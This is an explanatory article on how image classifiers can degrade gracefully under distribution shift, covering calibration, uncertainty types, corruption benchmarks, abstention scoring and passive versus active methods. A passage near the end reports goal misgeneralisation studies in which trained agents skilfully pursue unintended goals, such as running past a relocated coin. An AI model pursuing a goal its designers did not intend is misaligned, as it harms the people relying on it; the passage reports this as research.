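# How machine learning models can fail gracefully outside their training data without being retrained

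## Training data, distribution shift and model confidence

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers collect examples, each an input paired with its correct answer, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs closely match those answers. The trained model is then used on new inputs, some of which will eventually be unlike any of the examples. A model degrades gracefully if its usefulness on such inputs falls gradually and visibly instead of collapsing. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) surveys ways to achieve this in systems that process images.

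Much of this research concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one class from a fixed list. Suppose engineers train a classifier on clear images from one satellite to recognise nine kinds of land: annual crops, permanent crops, pasture, other low vegetation, forest, rivers, highways, housing and industry. In *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024) experimented with classifiers of this sort using EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 labelled satellite images. EuroSAT has a tenth class, sea and lakes, which the imaginary classifier lacks.

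### Why a model depends on its training data

The standard reasoning, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out, starts from a probability distribution $P$ over pairs of inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$. This is the training distribution, the source of the examples. A loss function $\ell$ gives each answer a penalty, and the aim is a function $h$ whose average penalty over the whole of $P$ is low:

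$$R(h) = \int \ell(h(x), y)\, dP(x, y)$$

Nobody can compute this quantity, because nobody has $P$ itself. Training therefore minimises the average penalty on the $N$ examples at hand:

$$R_{emp}(h) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

The average over the examples is a sensible estimate of the average over $P$ if the examples are independent draws from $P$. If later inputs come from a different source, the estimate is for the wrong population, just as a poll of a random sample of one country's voters doesn't estimate another country's vote.

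Many different functions can fit the same training examples. For example, one rule might identify forest by its dark green colour and another by its rough texture. On clear images the two rules may always agree, so the training data provide no basis for choosing between them. Thin haze washes out the colour but leaves some of the texture, so the rules disagree on hazy images. Which rule the trained model resembles depends on details of the model and training procedure that nobody chose with haze in mind. The model may do well on hazy images, but its score on clear ones is not evidence that it will.

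*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "closed-world assumption" for the belief that inputs after deployment come from the same distribution as the training data. An input that the training distribution would rarely or never produce is out-of-distribution (OOD).

### Cloud, a new sensor and a lake

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of its inputs or labels after deployment. Several kinds might affect the satellite classifier.

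First, thin cloud covers a forest. The pixels change, but the correct answer is still "forest", which is one of the nine classes. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while the rule connecting inputs to answers, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Next, the operators launch a satellite with a different sensor, and its images differ in colour and resolution. This is a larger covariate shift. Then an image of a lake arrives. This is a semantic shift, because the correct answer is not among the nine classes.

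A better classifier might label the cloudy forest correctly, because the right class is among the nine available, but no ranking of those classes can produce a correct label for the lake, since even "river" is wrong. Researchers therefore mostly use covariate shift to test whether a model still answers correctly, and semantic shift to test whether a system can detect inputs on which it should make no prediction, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues note.

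Semantic and covariate shift can occur together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes. For a system trained on daytime pictures with no bicycle class, a bicycle is a semantic shift, night-time is a covariate shift, and a bicycle at night is both. Covariate shift assumes that the correct answer stays the same, which makes little sense once cloud covers the whole image and no one could tell what lies underneath. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues study satellite models under simulated cloud, and they therefore call their shifts covariate only to the extent that the label remains recoverable.

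Shifts differ in size as well as in kind, and Ekim and colleagues describe a spectrum from near to far. Changes in season, cloud cover or the age of a sensor are near shifts, because the images still come from the same satellite source. A new satellite platform, a new type of sensor or a different sort of imagery is a far shift. Ekim and colleagues regard near shifts as harder to detect, because the differences are subtler.

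The vocabulary is not settled. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a collection of tests for OOD detection, reserves "near-OOD" for inputs with new classes in a familiar style, and "far-OOD" for inputs that also differ obviously in style. By these definitions, the lake from the original satellite is near-OOD and the cloudy forest is neither. The meaning of "concept shift" varies even more. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) it means that the correct answer for a given input changes, as would happen if a mapping agency redefined pasture, while in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) it means that new classes arrive. Anyone comparing results from two papers has to check their definitions first.

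### From raw scores to a confidence

For each image the classifier computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If the classes forest, pasture and river have logits of 4, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each exponential by this total gives about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, which add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.

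Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 14, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities. The probabilities also always add up to 1 across the listed classes, so when the model is given the lake, softmax divides the full probability among nine wrong answers, with nothing left for "none of these".

A classifier's confidence is the probability of its top answer, here 0.94. It is tempting to read this as a 94% chance of being right, but the arithmetic of softmax does not make it one. Whether the reading is sound is a separate, empirical matter, and the name for it is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

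$$\Pr(\text{answer correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, then, about 80 should be right. With a finite test set nobody can check this for every value of $p$, as few predictions share exactly the same confidence. The usual remedy is to sort predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

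$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of predictions in bin $m$.

Suppose the satellite classifier labels 100 test images. On 60 of them, its confidence averages 0.95 and 51 answers are right, so its accuracy is 0.85 and the gap is 0.10. On the other 40, its confidence averages 0.60 and 26 answers are right, so its accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

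Pooling all 100 images into a single bin lowers the ECE to 0.04, the difference between average confidence (0.81) and accuracy (0.77), although the predictions are unchanged. The classifier was overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, so the errors partly cancel. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) identifies this dependence on the number of bins as the problem with binned measures. Lehmann and colleagues use 15 bins and also report the signed difference between average confidence and accuracy, because ECE alone does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

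A useless model can also be well calibrated. If ten kinds of land were equally common, a classifier that answered "forest" to every image with a confidence of 0.1 would have an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore often add a measure that scores each prediction separately, such as the Brier score. This is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest), averaged over all predictions. The worst possible score is 2. The probabilities calculated above score about 0.01 if the land is forest and about 1.79 if it is pasture.

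A model's calibration is always relative to a particular data distribution. Engineers can improve it after training, for instance by temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number. But a low expected calibration error (ECE) on clear images does not show that the model is well calibrated on other images.

### Randomness and ignorance

Even a perfectly calibrated probability of 0.5 does not indicate whether more information could reduce the uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this by comparing whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half in both cases. They could look the word up in a dictionary, but no amount of study would tell them how the coin will land.

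Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and relevant data would reduce it. For a satellite image classifier, young wheat and grass may look so alike at a given resolution that some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited training images, which makes it aleatoric. If the training set had no cloudy images, uncertainty about how to classify them is epistemic.

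The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the set-up. If the engineers add an infrared band in which wheat and grass differ, the uncertainty that had seemed irreducible goes away. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that extra measurements tend to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data to fit. Definitions of "epistemic" also vary. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), the term in this field usually refers to uncertainty about the model's parameters after training. Dymond's broader definition, which matters most for graceful degradation, covers any case in which the training data poorly represent what the model is processing, including inputs that are entirely out-of-distribution.

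A single probability cannot separate aleatoric uncertainty from epistemic uncertainty. A coin known to be fair has a one-half probability of heads. A coin whose bias could equally well be anything between 0 and 1 has the same probability of heads, averaged over all its possible biases. The difference may not matter if a system must answer regardless. It matters when the system can decline to answer or ask for more information, because more information helps only with epistemic uncertainty.

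Dymond divides epistemic uncertainty again, into known and unknown unknowns. An unknown is known if the designers can predict what type of unfamiliar data to expect, such as cloud in satellite images. A sensor fault that no one has ever seen would be an unknown unknown, which is much harder to prepare for. Similar terms have different meanings in open set recognition, the task of sorting inputs into known classes while flagging new ones. Yang, Zhou and colleagues explain that "known known classes" are those present in training and "unknown unknown classes" are test categories outside all of them. The lake would belong to an unknown unknown class under this definition, even if the designers know that lakes exist.

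Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that if the data distribution might change suddenly, both making a prediction and assessing its uncertainty become difficult, perhaps impossible. They give the example of a coin that someone might swap for another between tosses. Past tosses support an estimate of the coin's bias, with a margin of error, only as long as the coin stays the same.

### How researchers produce shift for testing

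To study how models behave under distribution shift, researchers need shifted data with known correct answers. The easiest way to get it is to deliberately damage ordinary test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the best-known set, ImageNet-C, from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy image compression, each at five levels of severity. The corrupted images are only for testing, and the rules discourage training on the same corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a model handles damage it has not seen before.

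Severity levels let researchers plot error or confidence against the strength of the shift and look at the shape of the decline. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative score, which subtracts a model's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones. Imagine one model whose error rises from 10% to 40% under corruption and another whose error rises from 35% to 45%. The first makes fewer mistakes on the corrupted images, yet it has lost 30 points to the other's 10. (The published score adds up the five severities and divides by the corresponding figure for AlexNet, an older network, to allow for some corruptions being harder than others.)

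Lehmann and colleagues built a similar five-step scale for satellite images. Their synthetic cloud covers about 20% of the pixels at level 1 and the whole image at level 5, and they also simulate sensor noise and the blur from a satellite's motion. Wrong answers at the top of such a scale can be poor evidence about the model. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of steering image models, uses ImageNet-C but leaves out level 5, on the grounds that the damage often hides the object altogether.

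Researchers can simulate semantic shift by leaving a class out of training. Ekim and colleagues train on nine of EuroSAT's ten classes, test on the one they left out, and repeat this for each class. Another common method is to take new classes from a separate dataset, after removing any images that belong to classes the model was trained on. Yang, Wang and colleagues had to remove 1,207 such images from one dataset.

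Artificial corruptions may not resemble the shifts that occur in the real world. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, point out that robustness to synthetic shifts need not carry over to natural ones. They assembled ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts. In Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for detecting tumours, the training images come from some hospitals and the test images from a different one. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes FMoW as a dataset of satellite images from 16 years and five world regions, which a model must sort into 62 types of land use. The test images date from later years than the training images. Both sets cover the same regions, but some regions have more images than others, so Koh and colleagues also measure accuracy in the worst region, which an overall average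 could hide.

Natural datasets give researchers less control over the shift. One hospital differs from another in equipment, staining and patients all at once, and researchers cannot increase the severity in steps from level 1 to level 5. Koh and colleagues also selected the shifts in WILDS, keeping only those that substantially reduced performance and leaving out others that made little difference. The collection is therefore suited to comparing methods under harmful shift, but it cannot show how often a real change of hospital, region or year does harm.

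## What it means for a model to degrade gracefully

A test on shifted data can show how much accuracy a model loses, but whether the model degrades gracefully depends on how it loses that accuracy. Different fields have had different ideas of what counts as graceful. The term came to machine learning from computer engineering, where it described systems that keep providing some service after something goes wrong.

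### From failing machines to unfamiliar inputs

*Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) offered a way to state exactly what a degraded program may do. While a program can satisfy all of a set of constraints, it must meet its preferred specification. If a change in the environment leaves it able to satisfy only a weaker set, a looser specification applies, which permits extra behaviour that is "undesired but tolerated". In one of the paper's examples, a program should always take the oldest job in a queue, but another process has locked that job. The looser rule is to take the oldest unlocked job. The order is then slightly wrong, but work continues, and the designers have decided in advance how wrong the order may be.

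Herlihy and Wing call the arrangement of stronger and weaker specifications a relaxation lattice. Three constraints give eight possible sets of constraints, and ten give 1,024. *Robust Self-Configuring Embedded Systems* criticises the method for this exponential growth, because designers must specify a response for every point in the lattice. It proposes building the model from subsystems and components instead. The problem would be worse for an image classifier, because nobody can list all the ways an image might be unusual.

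Fault tolerance is a related but stronger guarantee that a system will behave correctly as long as its failures fit an assumed failure model, typically a cap on how many parts may fail at once. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007) observe that real systems sometimes violate these assumptions and may then become completely unavailable. They propose graceful degradation as a complement to fault tolerance, so that behaviour remains meaningful after the assumptions fail. Similarly, a classifier's test accuracy is evidence about inputs from the training distribution, and someone still has to decide what should happen with other inputs.

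Computer scientists have also used the term to describe the kind of failure, regardless of its size. In *Benign Failure Models for Shared Memory*, an object built from several components degrades gracefully if, when too many of them fail, the object fails only in the ways that its components do. If the components can fail only by not responding, the object may stop responding too, but it must not return false data. The distinction is also useful for classifiers, because a missing answer and a wrong answer can have very different consequences.

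Neural network researchers were using the term "graceful degradation" by the 1980s. A network's knowledge lies in the strengths of many connections, so destroying a few units tends to weaken its performance a little without erasing any one ability. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton also applied the term to faulty inputs. They describe a small network that stores facts about the members of two fictional gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Activating "Shark" and "in his 20s" retrieves Ken, the only person who fits. If a description contains a mistake, the network still favours the right person unless the mistake makes the description fit somebody else better, in which case it retrieves the wrong person.

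The older sense, surviving damage, is still in use. Psychologists damage artificial networks on purpose to imitate brain injury. They have removed units or connections, scaled the connection weights, and added noise to the weights or to the units' activity (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020, *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*). Senysh and Bychkov (2025), in *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, run every artificial neuron on its own cheap microcontroller. During training they switch off each hidden neuron at random half the time, so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. If a microcontroller later breaks, its output counts as zero and the others keep running.

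Senysh and Bychkov claim that their network stays accurate with up to 15% of its neurons disabled, which would be three of the 20 neurons in its two hidden layers. But tolerating damage does not protect a model from unfamiliar inputs. A satellite image classifier with no label for lakes cannot classify one correctly, even if all its neurons work.

Dymond writes that graceful degradation in machine learning can mean optimising the drop in a model's performance as it processes data further from its training distribution. He contrasts this with an older meaning, resilience to disruption in a system's architecture, for which he cites Herlihy and Wing. The contrast is a little too sharp, because Herlihy and Wing's method also covers badly timed reads, conflicts over locks and security breaches, and McClelland and colleagues had considered misleading inputs 35 years before Dymond. Dymond's definition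 adds the idea of measuring the drop against distance from the training distribution.

### Robustness, fault tolerance, fail-safe design and brittleness

A robust classifier keeps its accuracy when inputs shift, for example by labeling images of hazy forests as accurately as images of clear ones. But every model's robustness has a limit, and a robust model may or may not degrade gracefully beyond it. A less robust model might lose accuracy in light haze and still degrade gracefully, if its confidence falls enough for its users to notice.

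Fault tolerance and graceful degradation differ in what users experience. If the main power supply fails at the station that processes the satellite images and a full-size backup takes over, users notice nothing, so the station has tolerated the fault. If the backup can run only half the computers, images arrive more slowly, and the service has degraded gracefully.

Fail-safe design aims for the least harmful state after a failure, whether or not any service remains. A railway signal that turns red when it loses power prevents collisions but also stops the trains. A classifier designed this way would send every image to a human analyst at the first sign of trouble. Graceful degradation can end in such a stop, but a system that stops classifying images in light haze loses a lot of useful work.

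The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* defines graceful degradation in its glossary as the opposite of brittleness. A system degrades gracefully if it gets only slowly or marginally worse when things go wrong, for instance when it receives an unexpected input value. This definition covers the size and speed of the decline but doesn't require that anyone be able to see it happening.

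### Which kind of performance?

Dymond's definition doesn't specify what "performance" means. Accuracy is the obvious measure, but he also argues that the problem with out-of-distribution errors is how they occur rather than the errors themselves. He mainly worries about wrong answers given with high confidence. One of his examples is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which estimated a high chance of winning the one game it lost to a champion until a pivotal move changed the position.

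His answer also depends on what the operator needs. He imagines a drone surveying a coast after a tsunami. One version reports that it is unsure and recommends that people catalogue the area by hand. Another tries to identify kinds of vehicle it knows only from descriptions, and a third reports that land is flooded without naming the type of land. A score that counted only exact, correct labels would give the first and third versions no credit for those outputs, even if rescuers found them useful.

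A constructed example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four and declining to answer scores zero. Two satellite classifiers, A and B, each answer all of 100 clear images and get 95 right, so both score 95 − 20 = 75. On 100 hazy images, A answers everything and gets 60 right, while B answers only 50 and gets 45 right. If B had to answer the other 50 too, it would get 10 of them right, for a total of 55.

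| On 100 hazy images | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | −100 |
| Model B | 45 | 5 | 50 | +25 |
| Model B, forced to answer everything | 55 | 45 | 0 | −125 |

If performance means accuracy over all the images, A degrades more gracefully, because it falls from 95% to 60% while B would fall to 55%. If performance means the score, B degrades more gracefully despite being less accurate on hazy images, because it loses 50 points while A loses 175.

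More generally, let $\kappa$ be the share of inputs that a model answers and $r$ the error rate among those answers. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points and declining costs $f$, the average score per input is

$$S = \kappa(1-r) - c\,\kappa r - f(1-\kappa)$$

For model B, $\kappa$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 0.1. With $c = 4$ and $f = 0$, this gives 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 per image, or 25 points per hundred.

Whether A or B ranks higher depends on the penalties for answering wrongly and for declining to answer. If declining carries no penalty, B scores higher whenever a wrong answer loses more than about 0.43 points. Below that, A's 15 extra right answers outweigh its 35 extra mistakes. The penalty may be that low for a shop that suggests products to customers, but probably not for a rescue team choosing where to send helicopters.

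The costs also determine when a model should answer. If its chance of being right is $p$, answering beats declining when

$$p - c(1-p) > -f, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c-f}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer carries a four-point penalty and declining carries no penalty, the model should answer only if $p$ is above 0.8. If each declined image carries a one-point penalty for the analyst's time, the threshold falls to 0.6.

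This calculation needs an accurate $p$, so calibration could be a third meaning of performance. Suppose model A reports a confidence of 0.95 for each hazy image. Its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 35 percentage points, and a rule to answer only above 0.8 would let every mistake through. If it instead reported 0.6 for each image, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the rule would make it decline everything and score zero. That is much better than −100 but still below B's 25. Model B scores higher because its confidence differs between the images it gets right and those it gets wrong.

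### Measuring the decline

The simplest measure is accuracy at each level of severity. Researchers often reduce these figures to one average, which can hide a sudden collapse. The next table compares two more imaginary models on 100 images at each of five levels of cloud, and both models answer every image. One model's accuracy holds steady and then drops sharply, while the other's declines gradually.

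| Cloud level | Cliff model: right | Score | Slope model: right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95 | 75 | 95 | 75 |
| 1 | 94 | 70 | 90 | 50 |
| 2 | 94 | 70 | 85 | 25 |
| 3 | 93 | 65 | 80 | 0 |
| 4 | 93 | 65 | 74 | −30 |
| 5 | 20 | −300 | 65 | −75 |

Both models average 78.8% accuracy and a score of −6 over the five cloudy levels. But the cliff model loses 73 percentage points of accuracy in one step, while the slope model never loses more than nine in a step, so only the slope model degrades gracefully by the glossary's standard.

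A sharp drop in performance does little harm if the system signals it, so a gradual decline isn't always better. Suppose the cliff model has a warning that makes it abstain on every image at level 5. Its average score rises to 54. If the slope model has an equally good warning and abstains on every image once its score would be negative, its average rises only to 15.

When there is no warning, the slope model has a practical advantage because operators who check a sample of labels each week would see it getting worse at level 2 or 3, in time to act. The same checks would find nothing wrong with the cliff model until it collapsed.

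Plotting calibration against severity shows whether confidence falls along with accuracy. Suitable measures include expected calibration error (ECE) and what Dymond calls E99, the error rate among predictions made with 99% certainty. If a model labels 200 cloudy images with that much certainty and gets 30 wrong, its E99 is 15%, though its stated confidence implies about 1%. E99 isolates the mistakes that users are least likely to question, but it ignores any made at 98%, and neither measure accounts for how useful the answers are.

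Dymond's account of ideal behaviour has a similar gap. He says a classifier's optimal response to data outside its training distribution is total uncertainty, with no class favoured over another. That response suits the lake, but for a forest under thin cloud, the classifier would discard an answer that might well be right.

Expected score counts the answers, the errors and the fallback together, so it comes closest to measuring what an operator cares about. It also requires the most information, because someone has to decide how heavily to penalize errors and declining, and estimate how often each level of severity will occur. The averages above weight all five levels of cloud equally, but over a mostly clear region the sharp drop at level 5 might hardly matter. Where nobody can agree on the penalties, researchers can instead plot the error rate among answered inputs against the share of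 inputs answered.

### Two hard cases

A measure of how much a model's performance drops has to appear beside the level from which the model starts. A model that declines every input is worthless, but it scores zero on clear images and at every level of cloud, so its performance never drops. It would be perfect if graceful degradation meant only having a small drop, and it even beats model A on the hazy images. Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative score has a milder form of this problem, since a model already poor on clean images has less room to get worse.

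Agents, which choose actions instead of labels, can fail in a different way, by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often avoided the obstacles but ran past the coin to the end. Getting the coin and running to the end had both earned full reward in training, just as rules based on colour and on texture could both identify forests in clear images.

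In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skill in a new setting but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. Shah, Varma and colleagues stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that this can happen even when the designers specified the reward correctly. One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and learned to do this by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and received penalties.

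When the coin in CoinRun is moved, the agent still crosses levels as skillfully as before but collects the coin far less often, so whether its performance has degraded depends on what one measures. A measure of confidence could also miss the change, because the agent can be quite sure which jump will take it to the end of the level. Expected score would show the failure if the designers score the outcome they want. They would still have to think of moving the coin in a test.

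### Is a good uncertainty signal enough?

Dymond divides the methods for graceful degradation into passive ones, which leave the model as it is, and active ones, which update it. He describes knowing when a model is uncertain as a core idea in both. For passive methods, this suggests a simple plan. Engineers assign each input $x$ a number $u(x)$, such as one minus the model's confidence, and choose a threshold before deployment. The system uses the model's answer when $u(x)$ is below the threshold, and otherwise uses a fallback, such as a person or a default answer. This plan doesn't require the model to get better at reading difficult inputs, such as hazy images.

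The argument that this is enough for graceful failure rests on four premises.

1. **The signal is higher where the model errs.** Wrong answers mostly receive higher values of $u$ than right ones. A model that reports a confidence of 0.6 for every image does not satisfy this premise, even if 60% of its answers are right.

2. **This remains true as inputs drift.** The signal has to keep separating right answers from wrong ones in haze, in heavy cloud and on images from a new sensor, where the engineers may have had no labelled examples to test it on.

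3. **A rule fixed before deployment still works afterwards.** This asks for more than the second premise. Suppose the engineers set the threshold at 0.2, and haze then halves every value of $u$. Wrong answers still have higher values than right ones, but a wrong answer that would have received 0.3 now receives 0.15, and the system accepts it.

4. **The fallback costs less than the errors it replaces.** On the 50 hazy images that model B declined, it would have given ten right answers and 40 wrong ones, for a score of −150. An analyst who handles those images is therefore worth using only if the cost, after allowing for the analyst's own mistakes, is below three points per image.

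If all four premises hold, the system scores higher by declining some inputs than by answering all of them, and this remains true as inputs drift, without any change to the model.

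## Passive and active methods, and how surveys divide them

In Dymond's terms, a method that sets a threshold in advance and leaves the model alone is passive, while one that updates the model after deployment is active. The choice affects how much maintenance a system needs, how engineers verify it and what it can still do when its inputs change.

### Six kinds of method

Dymond sorts passive methods by what the system does with an uncertain input, and active methods mainly by how much the model has to change.

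| Kind of method | Response to unfamiliar inputs | Subdivisions |
|---|---|---|
| Passive: accurate epistemic uncertainties | Report the uncertainty | From data or training; from the model; post hoc |
| Passive: zero-shot classification | Choose a class that had no training examples | Conventional; generalised |
| Passive: hierarchical classification | Give a broader class | With or without embeddings (numerical representations of classes) |
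| Active: active and continual learning | Update the model on a few inputs at a time | Active: pool-based or stream-based. Continual: based on regularisation, memory or the model |
| Active: domain adaptation | Retrain for a new environment | Single-step; multi-step |
| Active: meta-learning | Learn a new task quickly | Memory-based; gradient-based |

If the satellite classifier receives an image of the lake, an uncertainty estimate could flag it for an analyst. A zero-shot classifier might use a written description to label it "lake", and a hierarchical one might assign only the broader label "water".

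The uncertainty estimates come from different stages of building a model. Engineers can add data during training, as Sensoy and colleagues did when they trained a classifier on artificial OOD images they had generated. They can also build uncertainty into the model. A Bayesian neural network, for instance, has a probability distribution for each parameter instead of a single value, so repeated runs on one image give a spread of answers. Post hoc methods, such as temperature scaling, work on the output of a finished model.

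Dymond acknowledges that many methods combine these ideas, and his own sorting shows how hard they are to separate. He cites the same work by Lee and colleagues under both data and post hoc methods. He also lists Posterior Networks, by Charpentier and colleagues, as post hoc, although it has its own encoder and is trained with a special loss function, so engineers could not simply attach it to a classifier already in use.

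In zero-shot classification, the conventional test contains only classes that were missing from training. The generalised test also includes classes seen in training. Dymond considers it more relevant because a deployed classifier still has to recognise familiar classes, such as forests.

Active methods include "active learning", in which an algorithm selects the inputs that would be most useful for a person to label. It may choose from a stored pool or decide about each input as it arrives. Continual learning keeps training the model on a stream of new data. Domain adaptation suits a larger change in which the task stays the same, such as moving a survey drone to a new landscape. If the task changes too, meta-learning may help by training a model on many tasks so that it can learn another from a few examples.

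### Reasons for choosing one or the other

Passive systems need less maintenance after deployment, and they suit places where engineers have little access to them. They are also easier to verify. If a model changes after release, the tests on the released version no longer apply to the version in use, so someone has to repeat them or find a way to limit what an update can do. But Dymond points out that a passive system will probably lose some usefulness outside the training distribution, even if it can offer zero-shot or coarser answers.

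The available data may determine which kind of method to use. Dymond recommends passive methods when there is no data from the new environment, because there is nothing to retrain on. If there are plenty of unlabelled images, domain adaptation can use them, and if there are a few labelled ones, meta-learning or active learning may be better.

He also advises using passive methods where the environment is unlikely to change. Since graceful degradation matters only when inputs do change, this advice makes more sense as a point about how long a change lasts. If one satellite image in a hundred shows a lake, an analyst can handle the warnings. If the operators replace the sensor and every image becomes unfamiliar, a system that only signals uncertainty may flag every image for the analyst, and retraining becomes much more attractive.

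#### Do passive warnings work on unknown unknowns?

Dymond claims that systems that communicate uncertainty will often work on unknown unknowns, because they don't need extra information about the unfamiliar data. The studies he reviews give this claim only limited support. He notes that Pawlowski and colleagues, who used one network to generate the parameters of another, considered only known unknowns. Geifman and colleagues, who took confidence estimates from earlier versions of a network, did not test on OOD data.

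Posterior Networks are better evidence for his claim. They are trained without OOD examples, and by Dymond's account they performed well on classes left out of training, on other datasets and on shifted data. But one design's success on chosen test sets doesn't show how often such designs succeed.

A method that needs no information about unfamiliar inputs may still work poorly without it. Yang and colleagues report that training with collected OOD examples can greatly improve detection, but that the results depend heavily on how those examples relate to the ones that arrive later. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a theoretical argument that detection from familiar data alone may be limited. The claim about unknown unknowns is therefore plausible for inputs that affect the uncertainty estimate, but nobody can know in advance whether a new sensor fault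 will affect it.

#### Do active systems keep working?

According to Dymond, active approaches "will not lose functionality when changing environments or tasks", provided they receive updates. This can be true only after an update succeeds. Until then, an active system still runs the old model and needs the same warnings and fallback as a passive one. If it selects only low-confidence images for an operator to label, it will also miss mistakes made with high confidence.

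Dymond describes one risk of updating a model, catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. He also says that domain adaptation and meta-learning require preparation for the target distribution, so they cannot handle unknown unknowns.

Updating a model without labels can reward a useless one. Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled new data to adapt a trained model before it makes predictions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) describes methods that do this by minimising entropy, a measure of how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. Entropy is zero when one class receives all the probability, so a satellite classifier that labels every image "forest" with complete confidence achieves the lowest possible entropy.

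A common correction is to maximise

$$I = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average } H(\text{individual prediction})$$

where $H$ is entropy. The first term rewards the use of many classes over the whole dataset, and the second penalises uncertainty about single images. The classifier that always answers "forest" now scores 0 − 0 = 0. One that confidently assigns equal numbers of images to all nine classes scores ln 9, or about 2.2.

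But suppose the new region is 90% forest and 10% pasture. Perfect predictions would score only about 0.33, so the method rewards the classifier for mislabeling some of the forest. Liang and colleagues mention variants that compare the predictions with unequal class proportions. These variants require knowing the proportions or estimating them from the model's own uncertain predictions.

### Where the boundary lies

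If a passive method is defined as one that needs no further optimisation after deployment, temperature scaling is clearly passive and full retraining is clearly active. Other cases are harder to classify, such as a system that gives different answers as new data accumulate even though its parameters stay fixed.

One way to divide methods is by the type of calculation they use. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) counts a process as training only if it involves backpropagation, which calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Fitting a simple model such as logistic regression does not count. This convention helps hospitals judge how easily they can add a detector to an existing model, but not whether the system will keep behaving as it did in tests.

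Since verification is a main reason for choosing a passive method, a better criterion is whether the tested system remains the system in use. A method is passive if it meets two conditions after release:

1. Nothing adjustable in the system changes, even temporarily. This includes parameters, stored statistics, thresholds and prompts that the system optimises.
2. The answer to one input does not depend on other inputs, labels or documents that arrive after release.

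Engineers could check the second condition by submitting the same image again a year later, alongside different images. The result should be the same, apart from any randomness built into the method. A method that fails either condition counts as active under this criterion.

| Case | Meets condition 1 | Meets condition 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction fitted on held-out data before release | Yes | Yes | Passive |
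| Batch-normalisation statistics recomputed on new inputs | No | No | Active |
| Parameters adapted to one image, then reset | No | Yes | Active |
| Labels adjusted to agree with similar new inputs | Yes | No | Active |
| Prompt with examples fixed before release | Yes | Yes | Passive |
| Prompt with examples collected after release | Yes | No | Active |
| Retrieval from a frozen archive | Yes | Yes | Passive |
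| Retrieval from a growing archive | Yes | No | Active |

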